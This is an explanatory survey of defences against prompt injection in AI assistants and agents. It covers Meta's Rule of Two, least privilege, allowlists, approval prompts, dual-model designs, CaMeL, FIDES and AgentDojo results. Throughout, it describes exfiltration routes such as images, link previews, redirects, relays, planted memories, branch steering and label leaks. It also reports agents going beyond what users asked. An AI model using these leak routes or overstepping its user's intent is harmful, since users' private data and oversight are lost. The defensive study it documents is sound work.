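| C: free sending | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or sends a draft after the user has checked it | The attacker never receives the data | Automatic replies to new people |

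Without access to private data, Email-Bot can hardly work as a mail assistant. Removing that access suits other tasks better, such as web research in a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts.

Limiting the assistant to trusted senders doesn't fully protect the user, because people forward text they didn't write. If the letting agent forwards the stranger's "revised schedule" for Harbour Street, the injected text arrives from a trusted address. An attacker could also take over the letting agent's account.

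Restricting what the assistant sends probably inconveniences most users the least, since they are used to reading an email before sending it. But the developer then has to restrict every outbound channel. The attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT used images, links, generated documents and DNS lookups, and a calendar event or a pull request can also serve as a channel.

An agent can also move from one version to another during a session. Suppose a user wants to know whether the Harbour Street rent is high for the area. The assistant first searches the web for local rents, with no access to the user's mail. The application then shuts off all outbound communication and lets the assistant open the lease. A hostile web page may still be in the context window and could distort the answer, but the assistant can't send the lease anywhere.

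Meta describes this kind of switch as one-way, because restoring web access afterwards would put all three properties in one session. The arrangement also doesn't work when the assistant needs the private data first, as when it has to find the surveyor's name in the user's mail before looking him up online.

### Limiting what the assistant reads

The simplest way to limit untrusted input is to leave some sources out of retrieval. If Slack AI had searched only the channels its user had joined, it would not have found the attacker's message in PromptArmor's demonstration. Excluding outside mail from Copilot's searches would likewise have stopped EchoLeak. But both measures also keep out text that users need, such as customers' emails.

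Meta suggests a finer filter for a coding agent that works inside a company. The filter admits only material written by approved authors, and people review anything it wrongly excludes. This requires a reliable record of authorship, which a company is more likely to have for its own code than for the text of a forwarded email.

Filters also need retesting whenever the system around them changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends including injection attacks in the automated tests for each new version, because a change to a prompt or a retrieval system can create a vulnerability. It combines source restrictions with a short list of tools for each task, which limits what an injection can do if it gets through.

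Labelling is milder than exclusion because the application keeps the outside text but marks it as data from a particular source. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines the design of a harness, the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools. One of the paper's rules is to separate outside text and mark it as data, although the researchers admit their own harness doesn't fully do so. They don't settle whether this changes a model's behaviour under injection, which fits the evidence that models recognise a speaker largely by style.

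A label is more dependable when ordinary code uses it. In the same harness, a separate checker decides whether to allow an action and never counts outside text as the user's consent. The researchers report having tested this. Careless reuse can also make a label unreliable. The researchers describe a system that treats text inside "reminder" tags as authoritative but also places recalled memories inside those tags, so a planted memory would gain the authority of a reminder.

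### Limiting what the assistant can reach

Least privilege, which limits each of an assistant's tasks to the access it needs, reduces what an attacker can get, though it doesn't make the model less likely to obey injected text. Suppose a mailbox holds 30,000 messages, 60 of them in a folder for Harbour Street. If a session can open only that folder, an injection can reach at most 60 messages, or 0.2% of the mailbox. If the folder contains only mail from the letting agent, the session can't open the stranger's email either.

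The drawback is that someone has to choose the folder first. People connect an assistant to their mail partly so they don't have to remember where things are.

Companies can do some of this automatically. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) describes a system that creates a token for each task, recording who requested it and what it covers. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works only for a particular resource and action. OpenAI recommends handling credentials outside the context window so the model can't read them or repeat them to an attacker.

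Short-lived credentials also limit the damage after someone discovers an attack. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may not cancel a token already issued to another service, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so a security team has to do both.

Permissions still can't fully describe what a user wants. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that is processing invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay that vendor that amount, but nobody asked it to renew a contract. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described similar cases, in which agents did more than asked while staying within their permissions.

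Separate sessions help keep one task's untrusted text away from another task's private data. GitHub's advice to use different tokens for different projects and Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session both work this way. But saved memory can undo the separation, as Radware showed when it planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so a developer who relies on separate sessions has to isolate the memory too.

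### Limiting where data can go

Automatic image loading was one of the first channels vendors tried to close. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger sent his early 2023 report to both Microsoft and OpenAI, and Microsoft responded that May with a content security policy that generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images.

Link previews create the same problem in messaging apps. When a message contains a link, the app may fetch the page to show its title and picture. If an assistant posts a link with stolen data in its address, the preview sends the data before anyone clicks. PromptArmor reports that people who use the OpenClaw agent through Telegram are exposed to this by default. Willison (2024), citing Rehberger, notes that an app that posts to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages.

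A list of allowed destinations can also cover other requests. Developers who give Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, internet access can restrict that access to chosen domains and certain kinds of web request. OpenAI marks this access and some other network features with an "Elevated Risk" label, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

A destination list fails if an allowed site will forward requests to a site that isn't on the list. Suppose the list includes a mapping service. An attacker can exploit forwarding in two ways:

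1. **Redirect.** The assistant requests an address at the mapping service that has the attacker's address and the stolen data inside it. The service replies that the page is elsewhere, and the assistant's software follows the directions to the attacker's server. A check that looks only at the first domain approves the request.
2. **Relay.** The mapping service fetches the attacker's page itself and returns the result. The assistant's software contacts only the mapping service, but the attacker's server still receives the data.

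Software that checks every new address before following it can stop the redirect but not the relay, because the mapping service makes the second request. Requests relayed through Teams and Bing bypassed Copilot's image policy in this way. To stop the relay, the company has to take the service off the list or prevent it from fetching addresses that strangers supply.

### OpenAI's check on individual addresses

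In OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), Spânu and Shadwell give redirects as one reason not to rely on a list of trusted sites. They also argue that a strict list would cause frequent false alarms, which teach people to click through warnings.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address against its crawler's records. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. For any other address, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

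If injected text makes ChatGPT add the detail about Dana's operation from the earlier example to an address, the resulting address is almost certainly new, since nobody has published a page there. The check therefore catches it even if it begins with the name of a trusted site that forwards requests.

An attacker can still publish a set of pages in advance and have the assistant send information through its choice of which ones to open, as in ZombieAgent. Rehberger also doubts that every team at OpenAI will apply the protection. The first version was missing from OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps.

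OpenAI says the check is meant to stop the agent from quietly leaking user data in a URL, and that it doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT, cuts off many outbound channels at once. It is unrelated to GitHub's setting of the same name, which hides outsiders' text. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for Enterprise, Edu and similar plans, and recommended it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. It began offering the mode to personal accounts in June.

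In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages. This blocks the method used in ZombieAgent, because the attacker's server receives no record of which copies ChatGPT opened. The mode also disables Deep Research and Agent Mode, which can act on websites, and prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. Users can still upload files and use memory.

Lockdown Mode restricts property C in Meta's rule and leaves the other two largely in place. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that injected text in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make an answer wrong. The user also loses current information and the long research tasks that made ShadowLeak possible.

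Connected apps are the hardest part to restrict. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when either conflicts with its protections. In a company's managed workspace, administrators choose which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. An administrator could not have confirmed this for the Gemini calendar event or the GitHub pull request.

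Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and users on personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI says the mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but isn't guaranteed to prevent it.

### What a person needs to see before approving

Meta's rule and OpenAI's link check both rely on the user when an agent needs to do something risky. Evoke Security (2025) objects that this "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Whether this approach fails depends partly on what the user sees.

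*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Injected text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, so the user can't detect the problem without knowing what went into the file.

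The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one version and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
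| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

According to the statement in the invoice example, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The statement didn't label this a violation. The facts came from software that recorded the agent's steps, so the volunteers didn't have to trust the agent's own account.

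Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information. Adding the statement to the full log reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment for differences such as the type of task, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement made no difference in the 30 decisions per version where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Even with the best version, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

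Commercial products usually show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of their approval prompts consist of a raw command on one line. A command can also hide its effect. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approving a request to run a script called setup.py allows whatever code the script contains.

The confirmation request in OpenAI's link protection is more informative because it shows the user what ChatGPT is about to send. A user who sees Dana's operation in a request to an unfamiliar site has a good chance of recognising the problem.

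### Approval fatigue

A well-designed permission prompt helps only if people read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding assistant, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do pay attention to some requests.

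Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Those testers did much worse than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study, where people who saw only a short description refused 45% of the harmful requests. The tasks and participants differed, and so did the frequency of harmful requests. On average, half of the volunteers' decisions involved a harmful request, while Anthropic's testers met one in a whole session. Real users may go months without meeting one, which suggests that Anthropic's result is closer to ordinary use.

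The 13.6% figure warrants caution because Anthropic published it to support a change to its own product, and because the testers weren't working on their own projects and so had less to lose. The study also covered commands, and people may read an outgoing email more carefully. But the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described approving requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists problems with user review as a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without any prompt.

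Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so text injected into them can't reach the reviewer directly. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study.

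This may satisfy Meta's requirement for another reliable check, depending on how reliable the check must be. In an earlier evaluation described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concluded that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

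Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that human approval doesn't suit an agent running in the background. It still prefers conventional software limits and human approval for present uses, and is researching whether other AI systems could supervise agents.

Approval at the moment of sending also comes late. According to OpenAI's guide for businesses, it "does not undo the sensitive read", and the data could still leave by another permitted route. Asking the user for fewer approvals may therefore be safer if the assistant also has less access, because the user can give each request more attention and a mistaken approval exposes less data.

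### Harm with only two properties

An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. For example, researchers got Gemini to open the windows of an apartment by planting instructions in a calendar invitation. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule in which every overlap between two properties is labelled "Safe", which is too generous.

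One reply is that Meta's property B covers "sensitive systems" as well as private data. Someone's windows are presumably a sensitive system, so the Gemini attack involved all three properties. On this reading, an agent without property B can change only things that don't matter much, such as files in a test environment. This makes the rule easier to defend but harder to apply, since developers have to decide in advance which systems count as sensitive.

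The other pairs leave risks too. An assistant that reads outside mail and private files but can't send anything may still give its user a false summary. An agent that reads only trusted material may still delete the wrong files. Meta says the rule doesn't cover mistakes by agents or less serious effects of injection such as misinformation, and that developers still need least privilege and other layers of defence.

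### Tools from different vendors

A developer can apply the rule to a single product, but users can still combine tools from different vendors and end up with all three properties, as they do with the trifecta.

Meta proposes that tools connected through MCP declare which of the three properties they provide. The application that runs them could then combine the declarations for each session and allow a call, block it or ask the user. That application is a sensible place for the check because it has the full list of connected tools.

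*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) takes a similar approach to skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. It defines ten dangerous combinations of capabilities and looks for them across skills installed together. Its version of the lethal trifecta combines access to credentials, file reading and outgoing network connections. It omits exposure to untrusted content, which depends on what the agent reads while working. A check at installation can warn a user about a dangerous combination, but only a check during the session can detect whether the agent has read untrusted content.

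Declarations can also be wrong or out of date. OpenAI's guide warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. It recommends keeping any new ability switched off until someone has reviewed it, and testing tools in combination as well as separately. A large company may have staff to do this, but a person who connects five services to an assistant at home has to rely on the application.

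## CaMeL and information-flow control

Meta's rule makes an assistant safer by removing a capability that its user may want. Other designs keep all three capabilities and try to stop strangers' text from influencing how the assistant uses them. Their designers assume that any model that reads a hostile email may obey it, so they don't give that model access to the tools.

### Two models instead of one

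In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

When the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the work goes as follows.

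1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text as VAR1 and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller sends the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the summary it returns as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains instructions to forward the whole inbox, they reach only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. The controller passes the quarantined model's answers to the privileged model only when it can check them. For example, it can pass on which of five fixed categories an email belongs to, because the category name can't contain an instruction.

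Willison nevertheless called his solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, and one mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. A hostile email could also make the quarantined model write a summary that persuades the user to paste private text into a website.

### Patterns for search and summary

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes the dual-model idea among six ways to build a safer agent. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The researchers accept that agents built this way can't do every kind of task. They think general-purpose agents that depend on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

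Two of the patterns suit narrow services such as customer support. In one, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. In the other, the application deletes the customer's prompt before the model writes its answer, in case the customer is the attacker. The remaining four suit an assistant that searches and summarises.

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile document can still change |
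|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any outside text | The details of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document, and a later step combines the answers | The answer about that document |
| Dual model | A privileged model handles text by name only, and a quarantined model reads it | Whatever the quarantined model writes |
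| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Any value the program takes from the document |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with a user who asks an assistant to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Hidden instructions in a file can make the model count it as an invoice, but they can't make the assistant open other files. The attacker gains little, since a fake invoice would have had the same effect.

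Summaries are harder to protect this way because they can't be written as yes-or-no answers. If a second model combines the separate summaries, it may obey an instruction in one of them. Ordinary code can join them safely, but the result is a list of short summaries rather than one account of the whole.

The researchers also apply the patterns to an email and calendar assistant. They expect this kind of assistant to lose little usefulness by planning in advance, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. But if the user asks it to answer an email from an attacker, the plan correctly includes searching the mailbox and replying to the sender. Hidden instructions in the email could leave that plan intact but change what the assistant searches for and make it send the results to the attacker, concealed in the reply with characters that don't show on screen.

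### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, identified a similar weakness in the dual-model design. Willison (2025) retells the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and says the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has put instructions in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the controller will send the document there.

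CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") tracks where each value came from. The idea is related to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. A language model has no fixed place to attach authority, so CaMeL attaches it in a program outside the model.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
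3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. The program can require the answer to have a particular form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes these policies as Python functions. If a call fails the check, the interpreter can block it or ask the user.

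### A summary for Ann

Suppose a user asks, "Summarise today's project mail and send it to Ann." Three project emails arrived today. Tom writes that testing has finished, and Mei writes that the project is £40,000 over budget. The third, from an outside address, looks like a supplier's update but contains instructions to send the summary to the supposed supplier and to say that the project is on budget. Ann received copies of all three.

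The privileged model sees only the user's sentence, and writes a program like this:

```
ann = find_contact("Ann")
mail = search_mail("project", date="today")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", mail)
send_email(to=ann, body=summary)
```

The labels below follow the rules in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which describes a related Microsoft system called FIDES. Under those rules, a value made from several others is only as trustworthy as the least trusted of them, and only people allowed to read all the original values may read the new one.

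| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's address | The user's contacts (trusted) | The user |
| Tom's email | A colleague (trusted) | The user, Ann, Tom |
| Mei's email | A colleague (trusted) | The user, Ann, Mei |
| The third email | An outside address (untrusted) | The user, Ann, the outsider |
| The summary | All three emails (untrusted) | The user, Ann |

Suppose the policy for sending email requires that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient have permission to read the body. Ann meets both conditions, so the summary goes to her. The outsider's instruction to send it elsewhere has no effect, because the program already had Ann as the recipient before any model read the email.

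The check matters more if the user adds that Ann has a new address, which is in one of today's emails. The program then has to use the quarantined model to extract the address, and the model may return the outsider's. A plain dual-model assistant would send the summary there. CaMeL's interpreter detects that the address came from untrusted mail, which breaks the first rule, and that the outsider isn't permitted to read Tom's or Mei's email, which breaks the second. It therefore blocks the message or asks the user to approve the address.

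The interpreter would also stop if the quarantined model had found Ann's real address, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The second rule can be just as inconvenient. If the outsider had sent the third email only to the user, Ann would not have had permission to read it, and the rule would have kept the summary from her. A developer could drop the second rule whenever the user has named the recipient. Costa and colleagues consider a disclosure intentional if it follows from trusted instructions alone.

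### The false summary

Neither rule prevents the quarantined model from following the other half of the hostile email. The model may leave out Mei's warning and write that the project is on budget. The summary is labelled "untrusted", but the policy allows untrusted text in the body of an email, so Ann receives a false report from a colleague she trusts.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a nearly identical example, in which an email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. They point out that a stricter policy could require the body to be trusted too. That would protect Ann, but it would block every summary that draws on outside mail, including accurate ones.

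Map-reduce would limit the damage. If a separate model summarised each email and ordinary code joined the results, the third email could distort only its own summary. Ann would still see Mei's warning next to a supplier's claim that contradicts it, though she would have to read three summaries instead of one.

The outsider could also put new instructions for Ann's assistant in the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention this risk for the dual-model pattern. If Ann's assistant had the same protection, it would treat text from a trusted colleague's account as trusted unless the "untrusted" label was sent with the email.

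The assistant's answers to the user also need a policy. FIDES normally treats them as harmless, though Costa and colleagues say developers can check them too. In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through an image in Copilot's answer, so a developer who skips that check could leave the same route open.

### AgentDojo

Most researchers in this area test their designs on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated office and banking tasks. It has four environments, each with made-up data and working tools. A user task might be to count today's appointments, and an attacker's task might be to send a security code to an outside address. The benchmark puts the injected text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and pairs every user task with every attacker's task in the same environment.

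| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Ordinary code then checks what happened in the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge too. They report how many user tasks the assistant completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's task succeeds. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the benchmark's later size at over 900 pairs.

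CaMeL's developers claim that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Other researchers' tests support the claim for security but not for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes another rival, compares CaMeL with Progent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against permission rules but lets the agent read tool results as it works.

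| Model running the agent | Attacks that succeeded: CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded: Progent | Ordinary tasks completed: CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed: Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 11.5% | 38.0% | 78.2% |
| Second | 0.4% | 5.4% | 40.4% | 82.1% |
| Third | 0.0% | 8.0% | 26.5% | 31.8% |

An assistant with no defence does far better on ordinary tasks. In Costa and colleagues' tests, one running on GPT-4o completed an average of 84% of these tasks across the four environments, but it also carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks.

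The SecureClaw team was promoting a competing system, so it had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL, and it had to adapt the code to run its comparison. But two teams found a similarly large drop in task completion. CaMeL's policies are one likely cause, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Any completion rate for CaMeL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the policies were on. AgentDojo also has no user who can approve a blocked action, so some of these failures would probably be approval requests in real use.

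The security figures also need care, because much simpler defences can reduce successful attacks to zero too. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested one that lets the model keep only the tools it predicts it will need. None of 576 attacks on the banking tasks succeeded, but the assistant completed only 25% of the users' tasks. Without a defence, only 4.3% of the same attacks succeeded. Such weak attacks can't show whether a defence would stop a determined attacker. CaMeL's design is better evidence, because no wording in an email can add a step to a program that the interpreter is already running.

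### FIDES: planning one step at a time

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program before the assistant reads anything. The model in Microsoft's FIDES chooses one action, sees part of the result and then chooses the next. FIDES shows the model any result that is as trustworthy as what it has already seen, and replaces the rest with variable names. In the Ann example, the model could see the date of the outsider's email but not its text.

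In FIDES, the model can query a quarantined model about a hidden value or read the value itself. Once the model has read untrusted text, FIDES marks everything the model does afterwards as untrusted. Its policies then block consequential actions, such as sending the user's mail to an outside address.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic assistant that reads everything directly. They also tested the basic assistant with FIDES's labels and policies, which barred it from acting once it had read untrusted text. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The last column excludes cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks but the researchers, on inspection, did not.

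| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack on both systems. Hiding untrusted text helped the assistant do more under those policies, but it also made the work harder, and GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES led the basic assistant with policies by 16 percentage points, up from 8 with GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so a current model might well do better still.

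### When the next step depends on an email

An assistant can't fully plan some requests in advance. If a user says, "Do whatever Tom asks in his email," the assistant has to read the email to learn what the task is. AgentDojo has a milder case, in which the user asks the assistant to pay a bill and the details are in a file. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as ones where the right actions depend on what the assistant reads. These make up over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks but only 5% of the workspace tasks, which are the closest to searching and summarising mail.

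FIDES can handle some of these tasks by revealing very little. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and names into a hidden variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A hostile email can cause a false yes and add an unwanted meeting, but it can't make the assistant do anything else. Costa and colleagues describe this method but didn't test the restricted answers because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

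CaMeL's program can also contain branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses branches much more extensively, for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen after every click before deciding what to do. In this design the privileged model never sees the screen, so it has to write instructions in advance for everything that might appear there, such as a login page or a cookie notice. Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr worked on both this paper and CaMeL.

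The resulting plans are long, with about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan never runs. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models working normally. This partly answers the objection that CaMeL can't cope with the unexpected. The approach works when someone can predict the possible situations, but not when the email itself defines the task.

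An attacker can also influence which branch of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering", in which false information leads the agent down a path that is already in the plan. For example, an agent whose plan includes closing cookie notices might click on an advertisement that looks like one. Separating the two models doesn't help, because the attacker hasn't inserted any instruction. The researchers tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, and devised attacks to test the limits of each. They expect any defence of this kind to work only some of the time.

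A policy can limit the harm from a wrong branch if the tools have clear meanings. The interpreter can treat "send email" as risky whichever branch calls it. But a click at a certain point on the screen might close a window or delete a file, so Foerster and colleagues left policies out of their system.

### Leaks that the labels miss

Labels follow data from one value to another, but an outsider can also learn private information from which actions the assistant takes, as ZombieAgent's choice among fixed addresses showed. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks, or leaks through the timing of actions. To prevent them, FIDES would effectively have to block every outwardly visible action after the assistant reads something private, which they consider too restrictive.

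Garby and colleagues found two leaks of this sort in CaMeL. In one, the interpreter fails to update a label because it skips a line of the program. Suppose the program starts with a public note containing "large balance: yes", and changes it to "no" only if the user's bank balance is small. If the balance is small, the interpreter makes the change and marks the note as private. If the balance is large, the interpreter skips that line, and the note stays public although it reveals that the balance is large. The attacker doesn't write CaMeL's program, so this leak depends on the privileged model writing such code while carrying out the user's request.

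The other leak arises because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt may depend on private data, so seeing whether it was blocked can reveal one bit. The retry code is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret bit by bit. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, acknowledges that its version inherits the leak through skipped lines and that untrusted data can steer its branches.

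Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language that tracks labels through every operation. They used the proof-checking software Lean to verify that it does so correctly for any program written in the language. An agent they built with it completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL does without policies, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The proof does not rule out some small leaks, such as revealing whether a program finishes, or show that the policies are sensible.

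### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's developers acknowledge this limitation. Willison quotes them as saying that users have to "codify and specify security policies and maintain them". Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies and hopes for well-chosen defaults with a clear interface.

Default policies could cover much of what is needed. Costa and colleagues used only three general policies for all the tools in AgentDojo, and a vendor could supply a rule about email recipients without knowing anything about the customer. Labelling the data takes more work. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, though they note that someone may have shared it more widely. They also labelled a type of field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it,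 but a company would not have a list of the attacker's entry points.

CaMeL's policies are code that someone has to write correctly for each tool, and even a simple rule can miss a case. *The Same Zero* describes a hand-written check, from a different system, on where data was going. The check looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "email", but AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so it would have missed an attacker's address in any of them.

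Labels can't express some of what users want. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the auditor was meant to get only the totals. A policy based on who may read the data would have withheld the raw rows only if someone had already marked them as off limits to the auditor.

When a policy is too strict, the interpreter has to refuse the action or ask the user to approve it. CaMeL's developers worry about "user fatigue", and the studies of approval prompts suggest this concern is justified. CaMeL's prompts could be more informative than most, since the interpreter tracks where the recipient's address came from and can show the user.

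CaMeL checks each action just before performing it, so a program that sends two emails may send the first and then have the second blocked. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it starts.

### Running cost

CaMeL uses more computing per task because it runs two models and has to write a program. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. On the median task, CaMeL read 2.82 times as many tokens as an undefended assistant and wrote 2.73 times as many. The same study tested a filter that cleans the results of tool calls before the agent reads them. The filter read about half as many tokens as the undefended assistant, wrote almost as many as CaMeL, and did at least as well as CaMeL on security in the benchmark. Unlike CaMeL's fixed program, though, a filter has to recognise each attack.

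CaMeL's developers reply that the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper, because extracting an address from an email is easier than planning a task. It might run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model would then see the request about Ann but none of the project mail. FIDES also makes extra calls to its quarantined model. Costa and colleagues had not tried to make FIDES efficient, but they suggest combining several questions in one call.
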